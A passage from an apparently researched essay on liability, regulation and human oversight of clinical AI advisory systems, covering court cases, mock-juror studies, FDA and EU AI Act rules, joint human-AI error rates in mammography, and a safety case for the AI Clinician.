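The few lawsuits over medical software do not all favour the developer as clearly as they seem to. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) cites a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a heart screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The judgment, available on FindLaw as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, is more complicated than that summary.

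Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015, some months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under a licence from the company HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements, and HeartWise staff in Texas entered them into software that compared each one with a set protocol and marked it normal or abnormal. The report put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

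According to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, one of the clinic's doctors testified that, as far as he knew, HeartWise never received the ultrasound images and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. The "normal" result was based on the clinic ultrasonographer's measurements.

His widow sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise, and the trial court dismissed all her claims before trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise. One reason was the licence, which gave the clinic the final say over patient care and so made the doctors responsible for interpreting scans and diagnosing patients. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols, but the widow had not alleged a mistake in either, and her experts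 had not found one. Her cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a man of 29 through a programme designed for people in their fifties, and said he was not criticising HeartWise. Her complaints were also about medical care, and both sides agreed that Alabama's medical liability law did not cover the company.

The court revived two of her other claims. One was for negligence against the doctors and the clinic. They had never asked the trial court to dismiss that claim, so the ruling does not show that they were negligent. The other was that HeartWise's advertising amounted to fraud. Sampson's family had looked at the company's website before he booked, and the court held that a jury could conclude the website had helped persuade him to go.

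A licence like this one probably protects a developer from claims that it should have diagnosed the patient, but not necessarily from claims that its software was wrong. It also did not protect HeartWise from having to defend its marketing, which is relevant to the companies that Smith and colleagues criticise for promising discoveries while telling clinicians to check everything. The case is only a rough guide to AI, because the software applied fixed rules and the judgment concerns one state's law. It does support Lawton and colleagues' point that suing a developer is difficult, because the widow needed an expert who could identify a fault in the software and did not have one.

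### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how AI affects that decision. They gave 652 people a short description of a patient suing a radiologist over a missed brain bleed, and 682 others a similar description involving a missed cancer. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie reported the results in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

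The radiologist always missed the abnormality, but the role of the AI varied. One group read about a radiologist who had no AI. In other groups, the AI either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it. One of the remaining two groups read that the AI missed the abnormality and was wrong in 1% of the cases it called clear (its false omission rate). The other read that the AI flagged the abnormality and that 50% of its flags were false alarms (its false discovery rate).

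| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI than when there was no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 or 14 for the cancer. An AI that made the same mistake didn't clearly help the radiologist unless participants also knew that the AI was rarely wrong about clear scans.

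Knowing the error rate helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case but much less in the cancer case. Each of the five groups had only about 130 people, so the six- or seven-point differences in the cancer case could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the two conditions and their consequences differently.

The participants' use of the 50% figure is also questionable. If half of the flags are false alarms, there is an even chance that a flagged patient is bleeding into the brain. That is a strong reason to look again, and it makes ignoring the flag harder to excuse. The 1% figure is a better defence, because a radiologist whose AI finds nothing has good reason to expect a clear scan. Participants may have taken "50%" simply as a sign that the AI was unreliable, and lawyers for both sides will care how a jury interprets it.

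A second experiment by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist used the AI. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse or harder to stop, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it.

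When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found a breach, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the figure is nearer 41%. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan first seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The experiment can't show whether participants cared about the extra reading or about the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's.

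This gives clinicians a reason to form an independent opinion even if doing so doesn't improve accuracy. In both versions the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did no better on average after seeing the AI's predictions, so a second look might protect the radiologist more than the patient. It also takes time, which is the objection to independent judgement.

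These experiments were very different from a trial. Participants read a few paragraphs and answered a question, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. In England, a judge would decide the case, not a jury. Participants also knew that the bleed was there, which makes any failure to see it look worse, and more than half found against the radiologist even when there was no AI. The experiments did not cover a doctor who gives harmful treatment because the AI wrongly recommended it, which is the situation Lawton and colleagues worry about most.

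Still, the results may influence cases that never reach a jury. Most American malpractice claims end in a settlement, and lawyers settle partly based on what they think a jury would do.

### Rewarding deference and extra tests

If jurors punish radiologists for disagreeing with AI, radiologists have a reason to agree with it. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and she is right about 990 of them. If she overrules every flag, she misses bleeds in ten patients. If all ten sue and jurors decide as they did in the first experiment, she would lose about seven cases, compared with five or six without AI. If she orders another test for everyone, she avoids all ten lawsuits, but 990 patients get a test they don't need.

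That many extra tests might be worthwhile for a brain bleed, but they might do more harm than good when a cancer is slow-growing or a biopsy is risky. In either case, the tests lower the radiologist's legal risk, and she doesn't pay for them. Baird made this point when the second study came out, saying that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests and everyone bears the expense. Neither experiment measured whether radiologists behave this way.

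The same could happen with treatment decisions. Dr Parker, the fictional doctor from the previous section, would rather not give an anticoagulant that the system recommends. If she withholds it and the clot grows, the patient's lawyer can point to the recommendation she overruled. If she gives it and the patient bleeds, she can cite the recommendation in her defence. She might therefore prescribe the drug even though she believes the system is wrong, which makes this different from automation bias.

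The law's demand for oversight discourages blind acceptance. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they chose the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such notes would make blind acceptance harder to hide, but writing them would take up some of the time the chatbot saved. A clinician who writes down good reasons for agreeing has also come close to forming an independent opinion.

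### Proposals for reform

Medical Protection is a British organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that doctors could face a claim whether they follow the AI or reject it, and illustrates the danger with two invented cases. The organisation, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, wants Parliament to make developers strictly liable for defective AI.

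In the first case, a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, her GP prescribes it, and a week later she needs surgery for a bleed in the gut. In the second, an AI finds nothing on the chest X-ray of a 64-year-old man with a cough. A radiologist, reassured, also reports nothing serious, and by the time doctors discover the man's lung cancer, it has spread to his bones. Medical Protection says the developer should share liability in both cases, but that current law could leave the doctor wholly liable.

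The doctors in these cases may still be at fault. Illness and poor appetite can strengthen warfarin's effect, so many GPs would have hesitated to raise the dose. The radiologist had the X-ray in front of him, and a later review found an abnormality that should have led to further tests. But it seems unfair that the developer might pay nothing. That is an argument for making the developer a defendant, though the doctor could remain one too.

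Medical Protection's model is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by December 2026. It makes several changes that matter for medical AI:

- Software counts as a product, including AI that comes without any hardware.
- Developers can be liable for faults that appear after the sale, for instance through an update or because the system continues to learn.
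- Developers cannot use a contract to exclude or cap their liability.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it, provided that it is at least probable.

These changes deal with most of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues identified. They do not apply in Great Britain, but Medical Protection expects them to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 because EU product liability law still has effect there. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against a developer when a patient in Liverpool with the same injury from the same software would not.

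Even strict liability wouldn't cover every mistake, because the patient must still show a defect, and a wrong answer isn't always a defect. The system in the example of 1,000 patients is wrong about 100 of them. If its developer had disclosed this error rate, a court might decide that the system had performed as people were entitled to expect. Those 100 patients would then be no better off under the new rules, unless the hospital was liable or the clinician should have caught the mistake.

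Some lawyers would rather keep negligence as the main basis for liability. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) argues that negligence lets a court examine what everyone involved did and divide the blame, for example between a hospital that introduced AI carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. She thinks a hospital's procurement staff should have to assess a tool and keep monitoring it, since doctors have neither the time nor the knowledge. But she concedes that this flexibility makes the law less predictable, because without decided cases doctors don't know what standard they have to meet. Guidance from professional bodies could help, as courts take it into account.

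The British government has not committed to Medical Protection's recommendations, but the health department told Healthcare Management that it would review them (*Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*). The department also said that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on AI. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability and planned to consult on proposals in the second half of 2026.

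In late October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework for dividing responsibility for clinical AI between the parties (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Two weeks later it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the association would hold that organisation responsible for harmful errors.

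The last proposal has the strongest case, because a physician who is required to use a system cannot choose whether to rely on it. The general shield is harder to defend. Physicians would have less reason to defer to AI out of fear, but also less reason to check its recommendations, and patients would depend on being able to recover damages from the developer instead. Much would also depend on how "as intended" is interpreted. A developer that instructs physicians to verify every recommendation could argue that anyone who followed a wrong one had not used the product as intended. If that argument succeeded, the physician would be liable again.

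Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor how their systems perform, since hospitals often can't see how the systems work. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the American regulator not to impose monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Without monitoring by developers, patients and physicians would find it harder to prove that a system was at fault.

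## Rules that require the clinician to be able to review the advice

A negligence claim begins after a patient has been harmed, but regulators can act earlier by setting conditions on the software before doctors use it. Some of those conditions depend on the clinician's own judgement. American law goes furthest, because whether the government regulates some advisory systems at all depends on whether the clinician can review the reasons for their advice.

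### The four American criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease, and the maker may then need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four criteria by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those criteria. The guidance is not binding, but it shows makers what to expect.

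The software must not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing. Programs that read X-rays or look for polyps are therefore devices, however well they explain their results. The software may analyse a single blood glucose result, but not a stream of readings from a continuous monitor or hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings from a patient's record, because these count as patterns.

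The advisory software must work with medical information, meaning roughly what clinicians would discuss with each other or with a patient, along with published studies and guidelines. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the scan itself does not.

The software must also support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The FDA takes "recommendations" to mean advice that may influence the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of treatments is usually acceptable, but an instruction to give a specific one usually isn't.

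Finally, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and must not intend them to rely primarily on that recommendation when deciding about an individual patient. The FDA advises makers to describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in tests. For each patient, the software should show the relevant details and flag missing or unexpected data.

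Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in how much the clinician can find out about the basis for the advice. One program, which the FDA does not consider a device, uses a patient's record to list treatments for end-stage kidney failure. It identifies the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports any missing data. Another program lists follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, using her record and the radiologist's report. Its maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites but doesn't adequately disclose which information the algorithm uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA considers this program a device, although it also offers a list of options and the decision is not urgent.

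The AI Clinician would almost certainly count as a medical device if a company sold it in the United States. It suggests specific doses for patients who may deteriorate within hours, and it uses repeated measurements that the FDA might well consider a pattern. The closest example of an exempt program interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. It is exempt only if the clinician can review the basis for those options.

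### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter, and many in the industry objected to it. A commentary by the law firm McDermott, *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, predicted that the agency would regulate many products it had previously treated as exempt. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version clearly classed software as a device if it gave a single, specific answer instead of a list of options.

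The FDA replaced it in January 2026 and corrected the new version later that month. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it was not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The FDA still holds that recommending a specific treatment disqualifies software from the exemption. The main change is that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. A program may therefore recommend one particular antibiotic, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

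Showing a single antibiotic is sensible up to a point, since adding bad options to the list has no benefit. But the software's output may be the doctor's only evidence that just one antibiotic is appropriate. If that output is wrong, no alternative appears on the screen to make the doctor hesitate.

The radiology experiment on explanations showed that a list is not necessarily safer. A maker could also turn a dose recommendation into a ranked list with the same dose at the top, and a hurried doctor might treat the list just like the single recommendation.

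Covington explains that the 2026 revision also moved the FDA's consideration of urgency to the requirement for independent review, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the same change for automation bias. Both fit more naturally there, because an urgent recommendation need not be an order, but it leaves the doctor no time to question it.

### Reviewing an opaque model or an urgent recommendation

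The FDA does not rule out machine learning. It asks for a plain-language account of the software's basis, even if the software is complex or its maker considers it proprietary. A clinician using an opaque model could read how often it was wrong in tests and whether the test patients resembled their own. That is useful, but it is a review of the model in general, which a hospital could do once for all its doctors.

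Good test results can also help justify relying on software, but the exemption is for software whose maker does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on it. The potassium result from the earlier example is different in law as well as in practice. The FDA treats the software that turns an analyser's signal into a potassium level as a device, so a doctor who trusts the result is relying on software that the agency oversees.

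Reviewing an individual recommendation is harder. The clinician can check the data that went into it and perhaps see which variables mattered most, but the data may have gaps that don't show on the screen. Software can report a missing blood test but not fluid that staff recorded only on paper, as in the sepsis case. According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association also worries that a recommendation might look plausible despite incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician might be unable to verify them.

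The FDA says that software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the advice independently. A program that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a medical device. Regulating it as one may improve the evidence behind the alarm, but does not give the nurse more time to review it.

The rule also concerns how urgent the decision is, not how busy the clinician is. A doctor who receives non-urgent recommendations for 20 patients in a day, and needs three minutes to review the basis for each, would spend an hour on review. The FDA's examples of exempt software assume that professionals will have "sufficient time and training", but a software maker cannot know how many patients a hospital will assign to each professional.

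Chatbots make the boundary less stable. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency wants to know whether the risk differs when generalists rather than specialists use a system, and whether a system may become more directive as a conversation goes on. A chatbot might offer four treatments at first and, after a few questions, tell the doctor which one to prescribe.

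### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

In the United States, letting clinicians review the advice can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. In the European Union, regulation requires human oversight, and a maker that provides it must still meet its other duties.

Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system.

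The article also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as advisory systems do. But awareness is a modest safeguard, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, but the Act does not specify how much. A hospital could therefore authorise a doctor to overrule the software but give her too many patients to have time to do so.

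These duties do not bind medical devices yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The duties will apply on top of the existing medical device rules, although purely ancillary AI features may fall outside the high-risk category if their failure would not endanger anyone. Some medical devices may also be on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* gives an earlier start date for that list, 2 December 2027.

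The European Parliament wanted to move medical devices to another part of the Act, so that the Act's requirements would apply to them through the device rules. The final agreement left them where they were, so Article 14 will apply directly. Team-NB, the association of bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, complains in its statement *Artificial intelligence* that the one-year postponement is too short because those bodies may need a new official designation before they can assess devices under the Act.

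### Who takes the final decision in the NHS

Lawton and colleagues cited 2022 NHS England guidance as requiring a professional to take the final decision. That guidance is still in force, but its current wording is milder. It mainly covers information governance (the lawful handling of patients' data), and separate NHS standards cover clinical safety.

NHS England's *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals*, last edited in May 2026, describes current practice as one in which professionals make the final decision about treatment, taking the AI's output into account. NHS England's *Artificial intelligence guidance for health and care professionals*, from the same month, tells clinicians to use their professional judgement in the final decision, which "should be made in consultation with the patient". Neither mentions clinicians' legal accountability. NHS England's *Guidance for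 patients and service users* assures patients that AI will not make decisions and that the final decision will be theirs.

These statements are compatible if the clinician decides what to offer and the patient decides whether to accept it. But a doctor who accepts a suggested dose after two seconds has still made the final decision, and the statements don't specify how much checking that decision requires.

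NHS England has reorganised the guidance but kept nearly the same wording. The earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence*, put the advice for patients, clinicians and data specialists on one page.

NHS England rejects blind acceptance in one passage of its guidance, warning that human review must be substantial and "not just a token gesture". The passage covers data protection law on automated decisions, which gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor approves every recommendation without looking, the decision is arguably automated, whatever the hospital calls it. NHS England does not explain how to tell a substantial review from a token one.

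### Making review possible and making it happen

These rules can make review possible by requiring or rewarding features such as a list of inputs and a way to override the system, but they have much less influence over whether clinicians use those features. The American test depends on what the maker intends, so software could probably keep its exemption even if doctors accepted almost everything it recommended. The FDA says developers may in some cases need usability tests, but these could show that clinicians understand the information when asked to read it without showing what they do at the end of a night shift.

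The regulators' best reply is that reviewing the basis for a recommendation can take much less time than reaching one unaided. If the software shows a kidney specialist which guideline it applied and which facts about the patient it matched, she can check the match without searching the guidelines herself. If that takes one minute instead of ten, she saves nine minutes and still has her own reasons for the decision. Premise 2, that advice adds little once the clinician has an independent opinion, would then be false for this software.

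Anchoring weakens the reply that the clinician can check the reasoning herself, because she saw the recommendation first. The reply is also weaker for an opaque model, which has no short chain of reasoning to check. For these models, American law relies on the FDA to examine the software as a device. Good evidence from that process could give clinicians sound reasons to rely on the software, but clearance alone doesn't show that it works at a particular hospital or that patients do better with it.

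Regulators can also fairly say that they oversee products, not hospitals, and so cannot decide how many doctors work on a ward. In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* suggests that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national regulation. That is probably right about staffing, but it leaves hospitals to find the time for review, when they may have bought the software to save that time.

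The rules also give companies a reason to describe their products as support. Lawton and colleagues point out that presenting a system as clinical support instead of diagnosis makes it cheaper and quicker to bring to market. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) advises investors that software has a good chance of qualifying for the American exemption if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear.

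This incentive does some good, because a company that wants the exemption has to disclose more to clinicians. But the FDA may not have examined the accuracy of exempt software before clinicians use it. The law therefore relies most heavily on clinicians' review for these products, and a doctor who skips that review may be the only person who could have caught a mistake.

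## Assuring the safety of the clinician and the system together

American and European regulators both expect clinicians to catch some of an advisory system's mistakes, so patients' safety depends partly on how well clinicians do this. Developers can count the system's errors by running it on thousands of past records, but the error rate that matters to the patient is that of the joint system, meaning the clinician and the advisory system together.

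Better accuracy may not help at all if the problem isn't accuracy. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) imagine a company selling software to a hospital to recognise deteriorating patients. They point out that existing alarms already identify many of these patients, but staff don't always step up treatment in response. A more accurate alarm would improve detection, but wouldn't by itself ensure that staff act on it.

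A study of a sepsis alert called TREWS fits their argument. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, it covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, and hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The same algorithm produced the alerts in both groups. Some of the difference may come from the patients, since clinicians might be slower to act on alerts for people with a confusing mixture of illnesses, who are also more likely to die.

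### The joint error rate

The joint system's error rate depends on how often the software is wrong and on what clinicians do in each case:

joint error = P(system wrong) × P(final decision wrong, given system wrong) + P(system right) × P(final decision wrong, given system right)

Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and clinicians wrongly overrule 2% of its correct recommendations. The table shows how much outcomes depend on how clinicians respond to the system's errors.

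| | System wrong | Final decision wrong when the system is wrong | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians err as often as they would unaided | 10% | 15% | 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 3.3% |
| Clinicians accept most of the wrong advice | 10% | 60% | 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 7.8% |
| The system improves and clinicians trust it more | 5% | 90% | 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4% |

The software is identical in the first two rows, yet the joint error more than doubles. In the third row, the developers have halved the software's error rate from 10% to 5%, but clinicians have become so used to good advice that they accept nearly all of the bad advice too. A developer who tested only the software would report an improvement, but in a hospital whose clinicians started in the first row, wrong decisions would have nearly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.4%. To get back to 3.3% with the better software,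 its clinicians could accept no more than 28% of the wrong advice.

In the third row, the clinicians also do slightly worse than the software alone. They correct its mistakes in 0.5% of cases and introduce their own in 1.9%. These added mistakes limit how much better software can help, because even if the system were never wrong, clinicians who rejected 2% of its advice would be wrong 2% of the time.

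### Breast screening as a redundant system

Researchers at City University in London applied this formula to breast screening more than 20 years ago. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram with prompts. The prompts were meant to help the reader notice these areas, but the reader still had to judge whether they looked like cancer. The researchers specialised in the reliability of computer systems, where engineers often have two components do the same job in case one fails. This redundancy works well only if the components tend to fail on different occasions.

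They began with the procedure that the makers intended, in which the reader examines the mammogram alone and then looks at the prompts. If the reader and the software miss things independently, the chance of missing a cancer is

P(missed cancer) = *mh* + *c*(1 − *mh*)

where *m* is the chance that the software fails to prompt the cancer, *h* is the chance that the reader fails to notice it, and *c* is the chance that the reader notices it or sees the prompt but decides it is harmless. With invented values of 10% for *m*, 20% for *h* and 10% for *c*, the reader would miss 28% of cancers alone and about 12% with the software.

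Strigini and colleagues decided that this model was too optimistic. As in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the reader's errors and the software's probably overlap. *h* and *c* are also hard to measure, because nobody can observe noticing and judging separately. Readers might also glance at the prompts first, or take a suspicious area less seriously because the software hadn't marked it.

They instead used the joint error formula, which works however the reader uses the prompts. They considered only patients with cancer, so every error was a missed cancer, and calculated the error separately for easy and difficult cancers. The figures in their worked example are illustrative, though they considered the sizes realistic.

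| | Share of cancers in ordinary screening | Software misses | Reader misses when the software misses | Reader misses when the software prompts correctly | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 14.3% |
| Difficult cancers | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 60.5% |

In ordinary screening, the reader and the software together would miss 18.9% of the cancers. If developers cut the software's misses on easy cancers by 90%, the joint figure would fall only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, although they are far rarer. Readers' decisions about easy cancers hardly depend on the software, since they miss 18% of these cancers when it fails and 14% when it works. For difficult cancers, the difference between these two miss rates is 50 percentage points.

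Using only the average of each column, we would predict joint misses of about 17.5%. This is too low because the software fails most often on the cancers where readers most depend on it. Mathematically, this pattern is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and an assessment based on average accuracy leaves it out.

Strigini and colleagues also warned against treating the gap as proof that the software influences readers. If both readers and the software found some cancers and missed others, readers would do worse where the software failed even if they never saw its output.

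### Which readers the prompts helped and harmed

The researchers had data from a British trial of the R2 ImageChecker, an early commercial prompting system. In the trial, 50 readers examined mammograms from 180 patients, 60 of whom had cancer, with and without the prompts. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers found or how many healthy women they recalled for tests.

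The software had missed too few of those cancers to show how readers reacted to its failures. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had correctly prompted only ten of them. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with the prompts. When they found surprisingly few cancers, the researchers asked 19 others to examine the same cases without the prompts.

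| | Cancers recalled by readers with prompts | Cancers recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Software prompted the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Software put prompts only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Software gave no prompts (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |

The researchers thought that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Even excluding those six, readers with prompts recalled fewer of the cancers (61%) than readers without prompts (73%).

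Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took an absence of prompts as a sign that the patient was healthy. The software usually put prompts on healthy patients' mammograms too, so a mammogram with no prompts was unusual, and the absence could seem more informative than a prompt. Some readers may have searched less carefully, while others may have noticed a faint abnormality and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

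But the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with prompts recalled fewer patients in every category, including healthy ones, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That would explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, since the gap was 25 percentage points for cancers without prompts but only nine for those the software had prompted correctly.

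The results also illustrate the earlier warning about influence. From the table, readers with prompts missed about 61% of the cancers that the software had failed on and 19% of those it had prompted, a gap of 42 points. But readers who never saw the software's output had a gap of 33 points between the same two sets of cancers. Most of the apparent dependence on the software came from cancers that were difficult for both the readers and the software. A hospital that only had data from clinicians using a system could easily mistake this shared difficulty for automation bias.

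Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looking for effects that might have cancelled out in the average. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without prompts, and each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled. A reader who recalled everybody would score zero and a perfect reader would score one; the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used regression to estimate how the prompts changed the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer.

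With prompts, the 44 readers with lower scores recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or roughly 32 more correct recalls in 1,980 readings. The six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with them, or roughly 13 fewer correct recalls in 90 readings. The software had correctly prompted 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

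The evidence is too tentative to conclude that prompting software harms experts. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and chose the dividing lines between the groups after seeing the results. The six best readers may also have been partly lucky without the prompts, in which case they would probably have done worse the second time anyway. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much because a reader's score was not significantly related to the share of cancers they found, but the relationship was close to significant.

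Other experiments support this pattern. *The message matters* reports that readers miss fewer cancers when the software prompts them correctly, but miss more than they would unaided when it fails to highlight a cancer. Patient Care describes a comparison in which computer assistance raised detection from 82.7% to 83.1% for visible masses that the software marked, and lowered it from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it did not. On those figures, the software would have to mark about 95% of the masses for the gain to offset the loss. These prompting systems are much older than current AI, but the small eye-tracking experiment with NHS readers described earlier found the same kind of harm with newer software.

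### A safety case for the AI Clinician

A safety case for the joint system has to include evidence about clinicians as well as software. Engineers would first define the intended use. For the AI Clinician, this might be to suggest fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours for adults with sepsis in intensive care, to a doctor who has examined the patient. Engineers could easily leave out the last condition because it seems obvious, but the doctor in the earlier sepsis case didn't meet it. If a safety case depends on doctors examining their patients, it should also include a limit on how many patients each doctor can have.

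The next step is to list the hazards. Festor and colleagues did this in their 2022 safety assessment using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that links dangers to the patient with requirements for the software. Because there was no agreed best dose to test against, the researchers asked clinical experts to identify clearly dangerous doses. They chose four situations, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Two involve central venous pressure, which is measured in the large veins near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid the patient has.

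| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous dose | How often doctors gave that dose to such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | The highest band of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
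| Too much fluid | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of 15 or more | The highest band of fluid | 37.4% |

In three of the four situations, the original AI Clinician recommended these doses less often than doctors gave them. In the fourth, too little fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the software with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, on top of the usual reward for survival or penalty for death. The doctors had given a dangerous dose at 2.2% of the points in the records. The original software recommended one slightly less often, and the retrained version recommended one at 1.9% of the points, 12% less often than the doctors.

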